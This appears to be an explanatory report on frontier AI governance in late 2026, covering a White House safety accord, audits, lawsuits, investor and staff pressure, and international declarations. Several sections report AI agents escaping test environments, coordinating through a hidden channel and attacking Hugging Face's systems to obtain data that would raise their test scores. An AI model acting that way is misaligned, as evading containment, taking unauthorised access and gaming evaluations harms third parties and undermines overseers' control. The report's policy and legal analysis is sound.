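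News reports give the pledge two names. Mascellino and Basu call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an order Trump gave that day, telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is the document's title according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The text is 308 words long and fits on one page, with a second page for signatures.

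Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams that train and run the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
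| Internal check | A separate team in the company | Makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Oversight | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems |

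Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The language about hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents, and it applies during training as well as deployment.

Suppose a company's monitoring should raise an alarm when a model under test contacts an outside system. The internal team might stage a fake contact to see whether the alarm goes off. The external auditor would repeat the test without warning the staff. If the alarm failed, both would tell the board committee, which would make sure the company fixed it. This arrangement could catch faults that the people running the tests had missed or chosen not to report.

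The extra layers add more safety if they fail for different reasons. If each of the first three misses one fault in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of faults get past all three. If all three rely on the same logs, and the logs omit one fault in five, at least 20% get past all three. An auditor who sees only what the company's own systems record is much closer to the second case.

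The audit is also narrow, because it covers whether controls work "as intended" but not whether they are adequate. A company that plans to examine one in every hundred of its model's actions would pass if it did so. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have had outside organisations judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate, which is harder but more useful.

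The pledge lists what companies "should" do, although the Free Press Journal says the accord "mandates" the four layers. The pledge leaves open whether the measures might eventually belong in laws or regulations, but commits the signatories to them either way. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

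Because of that last omission, even the worst possible report on a frontier developer could go only to a committee of its own directors. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires them to publish the auditor's opinion, so investors learn if the auditor has refused to approve the accounts.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. He said he would soon name a new official to lead AI policy. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. All three pursue people who misuse a product. Duball observes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that could act against the company that made the product.

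### More and less than in 2023

The accord covers some of the same ground as the White House commitments of July 2023, which several of the same companies had signed.

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, sixteen by 2024 | Six companies |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying, and social harms such as bias | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, alignment, and unintended access to outside systems |
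| Role for outsiders | Outside experts help to red-team models; bounties for people who report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Role for directors | None | An independent board committee oversees the controls and audits |
| Public reporting | A report on every significant new model | None in the four layers |
| Security of model weights | Limits on access and monitoring for insider threats | Not named in the four layers |
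| Sharing of information | Work toward sharing with other companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies to set standards and best practices |
| Relation to law | Companies intend to keep the promises until regulations replace them | Codification may eventually make sense; companies commit regardless |
| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

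The accord demands more supervision than the companies' 2023 pledges to the White House, which included neither an external audit nor a role for company directors. Red-teamers look for dangerous behaviour in a model, while auditors of controls look for weaknesses in the company. The summer's incidents involved both dangerous model behaviour and weak company controls.

The accord is less demanding on openness than the 2023 commitments. The companies promised then to report publicly on their significant new models, but the 2026 accord mainly produces reports to a board. Researchers who tried to score its six signatories as Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies of 2023 would have even less public evidence to use.

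The accord also falls well short of the Seoul commitments of 2024, because none of its four layers includes a risk threshold or a promise to hold back a model that crosses one. Under the accord, a board committee could learn that a model was dangerous, have the company fix the detection system that missed the danger, and still allow the model's release.

Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, while xAI signed only in 2026. xAI's signature could matter more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because the company had more to change. It came last on reducing risk in Stelling and colleagues' study, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators.

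### The argument over self-policing

Trump's main argument was that frontier models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to examine. This is true, and the shortage of experts is an obstacle to any kind of regulation. But the accord itself depends on outsiders examining companies' controls, and an auditor who can do that for a board of directors could also do it for a regulator.

Johnson gave a different reason for leaving the matter to companies. He said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the work of a House task force that had set out principles and legislative solutions for AI, and that consensus remained "elusive". The risk that a law will become obsolete is serious when "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", as David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, put it. That is a reason not to write technical details into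 a statute, but a much weaker reason not to pass one that creates a general duty and lets officials revise the details, which is closer to what Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as closed, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The signatories were more cautious. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", and Huang said that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "Safety is how trust is earned."

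*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI. It also noted that the accord left other governance questions unanswered.

At San Francisco's Tech Week in early October, founders and investors were enthusiastic for a different reason. ABC News reports that speakers at one event predicted the government's hands-off approach would raise profits for companies that build AI for defence and security. Higher profits would not show that self-policing prevents accidents, though they may well be good for the country. Many of these people run or fund start-ups, whose models no frontier safety rule would cover.

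Critics thought the accord did not change developers' incentives. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks, since the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. Robinson, who had seen the problem from inside a signatory, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a great deal of freedom.

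The accord's supporters could answer that developers may restrain one another without a regulator, as in the repeated version of the two-developer example. Regular meetings would help them agree on standards. But mutual restraint depends on each company noticing when another breaks its commitments, and under the accord each company's audit goes to its own board. If the six companies had promised to show one another their audits, the accord would have been stronger, even with no government involved.

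The accord's modest terms fit Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's account of promises companies make to prevent legislation. The Senate talks had stalled and the president opposed new rules, so a law was hard to pass and a short pledge without penalties was enough. The accord may have made the stalemate easier to prolong, if AI pledges reduce the demand for law as the voluntary environmental programmes did. It cannot have caused the stalemate, which Everett and Gold had reported that morning.

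The companies may also have been thinking about the following year. Three days after the ceremony, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. This would give a company reason to sign a pledge that pleases the president and also to point out, as Amodei did, that it is only a beginning.

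### Whether the companies have carried it out

The public has few ways to check whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the accord. A company does not have to announce that it has hired an auditor or formed a committee, so outsiders might be unable to distinguish a signatory that kept every promise from one that kept none.

Some of what the companies did that autumn matches the accord's text. OpenAI's November rules on containment, halt orders and staged review are internal controls of the kind it describes, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic five weeks after the ceremony. It is hard to credit the accord with either. OpenAI had its own incidents to respond to and had stopped its frontier training nine days before Brockman signed. Its board had also had a safety committee since 2024. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk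 reports since May, and it assessed how fast the company's research was accelerating, not whether its controls worked as intended.

OpenAI's new rules suggest that rising costs and competition do not fully explain why developers weakened their commitments in 2025 and early 2026. Companies added expensive commitments in November, when competition was as intense as ever. The improving prospects for federal law may have encouraged them, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. But the safety incidents are at least as good an explanation, and they would have given OpenAI a reason to tighten its containment whichever party controlled Congress.

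Better evidence would come from a signatory that had no external auditor or independent safety committee in September and later announced one, citing the accord. The company would name the auditor, say which controls the auditor had examined and disclose how many faults remained unfixed. xAI and Nvidia would be more informative cases than Anthropic or OpenAI because they started with less independent oversight.

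A signatory could also make its promises legally binding without waiting for Congress. If it wrote the accord's audit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, skipping the audit would break California law. Otherwise, it could drop the audit without telling anyone.

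## Pressure from courts, investors, staff and other governments, late 2026

The September accord sets no penalty for a company that signs it and then skips the promised audit. But if that company keeps telling customers that independent auditors check its controls, it might be breaking consumer-protection laws that long predate the AI industry. Starting in June 2026, federal and state officials used these laws to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI and to sue OpenAI. Investors, employees and foreign governments could also press developers on safety that autumn.

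### When a safety claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the states have similar laws. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decisions. The government does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

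A voluntary commitment gains some legal force once a company uses it to win customers. If a developer advertises that its staff watch experimental AI agents around the clock, but nobody watches at weekends, it has misled a hospital that chose its product partly for that reason, even if no law required it to watch the agents.

A company can still do less on safety without deceiving anyone. It can announce that it is ending the weekend watch, much as Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its promise to pause. It can say only that it "takes safety seriously", which is probably too vague for a court to call false. A promise about the future is also hard to challenge in court unless the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after dropping it. Consumer law is therefore much more useful for policing claims about present safeguards than for enforcing promises to hold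 back a future model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The day after the accord, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating both companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) later reported that the inquiry had begun in the summer and that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the agency had subpoenaed both companies.

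The FTC sent the demands on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators can compare the two sets of documents to look for advertised safeguards that a company's own records contradict. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

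The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. If the inquiry ended with an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its test agents as closely as it had claimed to, that voluntary promise would bind OpenAI but not its rivals.

The agency may not want to go that far. According to 杨's Chinese financial news report, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a senior FTC official told the New York Post that the investigation should not hinder American dominance in AI and that the agency was not asking companies to stop or change anything. The official also thought existing law was sufficient. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has accused the two companies of stirring up fear in Washington to obtain regulations that they could meet but new competitors could not. The agency was still recruiting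 technologists for the inquiry, after dismissing some who had joined under its previous chair.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI had faced four notable lawsuits over safety by mid-November, three of them from state attorneys general.

| Plaintiff and filing date | Main legal basis | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | OpenAI hid ChatGPT's dangers and suppressed internal safety warnings |
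| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, 29 September | California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws | OpenAI is responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Eight state attorneys general, 14 October | State consumer-protection laws | OpenAI misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety |
| California, 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it |

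The October suit mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, such as dangerous medical advice. It matters to a company's finances and reputation but has little to do with the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address. Florida's suit began with a similar focus. It names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of deceiving Floridians about ChatGPT while marketing it to children.

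In late September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models, Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The temporary order would keep minors off ChatGPT and bar new models that lack independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). It would work like a pause commitment, except that a judge would impose it. OpenAI's own training pause was still in force when Florida made the request.

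California's case bears more directly on developers' voluntary commitments. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. If the state proves this, it will have shown how breaking a voluntary policy can support a claim of deception.

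The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, the state's frontier safety law. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But nuisance law has an advantage over both. It requires the state to show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interfered with public safety, but not that the company made a false statement or broke its safety framework. Courts developed this doctrine for problems like pollution and blocked roads, and OpenAI can argue that it does not extend to software tests.

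In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of related profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would come to $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each customer as a violation, the fines could reach $2.5 billion.

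The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, and California now uses it in its case against the company. A rival with poorer monitoring would have had fewer incidents to report, so the case could penalize better monitoring. California anticipates this concern by accusing OpenAI of obstruction. The state subpoenaed the company in September and says it received mostly blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state is suing OpenAI partly for disclosing too little. Even so, other developers' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

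OpenAI said that California had singled it out for a problem that other major developers share (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. But a state has to sue one company first, and OpenAI's case involved the best-known victim, Hugging Face. The objection will be stronger if the other companies turn out to have behaved similarly and California takes no action against them.

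State suits are a somewhat durable source of pressure, partly because they aren't confined to one party. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat. The federal proposals to override state AI laws also mainly targeted rules specific to AI development, so general laws against deception would probably remain in force.

### The private suit over Hugging Face

Duball describes the non-profit's lawsuit as a class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many. However, Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) bases its right to sue on its own losses, saying it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. LASST seeks only an order that OpenAI and its agents stay out of other people's computer systems, not damages.

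An order to obey the law adds to the law itself, because a company that breaks the order is in contempt of court. LASST could then return to the same judge after the next incident with much less to prove.

LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the filters designed to block high-risk cyber activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, trying to get data that would improve their test scores.

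OpenAI might want to argue that it never told the agents to do this, but another California law, AB 316, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. That law does not settle whether a company "knowingly" enters a system when its agents do so against its wishes. The case may depend on what OpenAI knew about earlier escapes. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

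If LASST wins, developers will have a strong reason to improve containment, and any non-profit or business that suffers a similar loss may be able to sue on the same grounds. The reasoning would not apply to a company that broke a promise without intruding on anyone's computers, for instance by shortening a weapons test. Hugging Face, which could presumably show the clearest losses from the attack, is not a party to the suit.

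### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic became answerable to public shareholders on 19 November, when it held its initial public offering. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Before such a sale, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement was false about something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove the company intended to deceive them. Their damages are limited to the fall in the shares' price from the offering price, minus any part the company can show had another cause.

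These sums can be far larger than the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, which is $1 million. If Anthropic had falsely described a safeguard and its shares had fallen to $60 when the truth came out, buyers would have lost $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the whole offering.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, Duball writes, citing Reuters. The company said the autonomy of its AI systems could increase the potential for harm, since errors, misalignment or security failures might have real-world consequences. On 10 November, it announced in an amendment to the filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. No outside body enforces Anthropic's voluntary policy, but shareholders could have brought claims against the company if its account of that finding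 in the filing had been false.

However, a company can protect itself against the charge of hiding risks by warning investors accurately, even if its conduct is very dangerous. For example, it can tell them "we may release models before we fully understand their risks." Investors can sue only over their own losses, so a disaster that hurts the public but not the share price gives them no claim. Companies also tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, which makes it hard for readers to tell which ones the company's staff take seriously.

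Listed companies report their earnings every quarter, which may discourage them from delaying a model for safety reasons. If a developer has sales of $15 billion a quarter and a new model would increase them by a tenth, delaying the model for a month costs about $500 million in sales. Analysts will see the shortfall within weeks, but the accounts won't show whether the delay prevented an accident. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to balance profit against its stated public purpose. Shareholders would therefore struggle to sue them merely for being cautious, but could still sell their shares.

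Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, eleven days after its listing. Its shares had dropped below the offering price within a week of the sale, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above it. Investors clearly did not punish the pause severely. They may have expected it to be short, or welcomed it as protection against a scandal, and a few days of trading cannot show how they would respond to a pause that reduced revenue for several quarters.

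OpenAI has postponed its share offering, so it has not yet had to include its safety claims in a registration statement. It is still subject to general laws against defrauding investors, which usually require proof that the company knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

### Dismissals and fears among staff

Employees are often the first to know that a company has neglected a safeguard. Experienced AI researchers are expensive to replace, so a company has reason to listen when they threaten to leave. Employees' warnings can also reach the courts. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

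On 9 October, ten days after signing an accord that calls for independent evaluators, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, which the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

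The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

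Both accounts could be partly true. A company can reasonably restrict which documents its employees send to an evaluator, and an employee who works with that evaluator every week could break such a rule in good faith. Judging the dismissals fairly would require seeing the messages, the terms of METR's access, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside the safety teams.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. A researcher who is unsure what the rules permit will now probably tell an evaluator less. California protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible managers, but METR, a private organisation, is neither. According to 杨, the FTC's inquiry covers METR as well as the developers. The inquiry may have a legitimate purpose, but an evaluator that has to spend time and money answering subpoenas can do less evaluating.

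On 24 November, Axios reported much wider unease in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to the article, these models were far more capable than the companies' public ones and had proved difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

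The report said "many" without giving a number, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies' answers partly supported the report. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Six days later Anthropic held back, as one would expect if staff had influence, although the company may already have been planning the pause.

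Staff pressure could also reduce outside scrutiny of frontier models. Employees were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only, and Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe. The summer's incidents all began with models that were being tested. A company that stopped selling its best models but used them to speed up its research would avoid scrutiny from customers and independent researchers. Many employees also own shares in their companies, which gives them a financial reason not to push for a long pause.

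### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (English text published by the Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025.

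Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face and three smaller developers signed. Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia did not, and neither did any Chinese company. Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not on the list of governments.

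The declaration goes further than the accord on openness. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. They also plan a public repository, which could hold material such as testing methods and stress-test results. If they follow through, outsiders could compare companies much more easily than Wang and colleagues, who had to search each company's website for evidence.

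Developers also promise to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required a similar ability. The declaration does not specify when a company should use these mechanisms, so a developer could keep the promise by building them and never using them.

Other passages give companies wide discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so they might not have to change anything. The signatories also promise to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

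The strongest wording commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This mostly repeats the law in countries with demanding standards and requires nothing where no standards exist. The promise therefore becomes more valuable if governments act, but it cannot replace government action.

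In the declaration, the developers also recognise that reporting lines should protect internal researchers, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. OpenAI signed it a month after dismissing three researchers. Neither commitment would necessarily have helped them, since OpenAI maintains that it fired them for mishandling information.

### London and Beijing

Britain wants an agreement with more members. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent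 checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could fill the largest gap in the Paris declaration. Its language may be vaguer, however, because a G20 agreement normally needs every member's consent and the Trump administration has opposed binding rules. The plan may also delay British legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Labour promised in 2024 to make developers' testing agreements binding, but if international principles come first, the agreements would remain voluntary at least until the G20 talks end.

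China's government promised legislation more directly. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Later that month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

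Chinese law could affect Anthropic and OpenAI even though it will not bind them in California, because American officials and companies have argued since 2025 that restraint at home would let an unrestrained China take the lead. OpenAI's escape clause and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on what rivals do. If Chinese developers had to meet strict, verifiable safety standards, American companies would find it harder to cite them as a reason for lowering their own. But an official's promise to legislate faster is not yet a published standard, and outsiders may have few ways to check whether Chinese developers comply with one.

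### Whether the threat has returned

By late November developers had much more reason to expect penalties than in the spring, and the penalties would fall on the company at fault. Such penalties protect a promise far better when a breach is likely to become public. In the earlier example of two developers, a company gained 3 by dropping a safeguard alone and risked a penalty of 10. Suppose a court imposes that penalty whenever a lapse becomes public. If a failure to contain agents has an even chance of becoming public, because another organisation may find intruders on its servers, the expected penalty is 5 and the company keeps the safeguard. If a shortened test for biological weapons has only a one in twenty chance of becoming public, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the company shortens the test.

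Binding rules were further off. The US government, which has the most power over American developers, was not among the Paris signatories and was sending mixed signals. In early October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced what Curi calls an "industry-wide mandate" to report and fix incidents immediately. But Congress had passed no law creating such a duty, and Trump still opposed one.

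The effect of these pressures on what companies did is difficult to detect. OpenAI published its stricter rules for testing in November, after California's subpoena and the FTC's demands, so fear of penalties may have contributed to them. But the company had begun pausing its training in August, before California or the FTC is known to have demanded its records on the safety incidents.

Two of the requests before the courts go beyond punishing false claims. Florida wants OpenAI to have independent guardrails before it builds new models. California wants a judge to end an alleged nuisance, which could mean telling the company how to run its tests. Either order could force OpenAI to hold back in ways that no state legislature has required, but it would not bind Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic.
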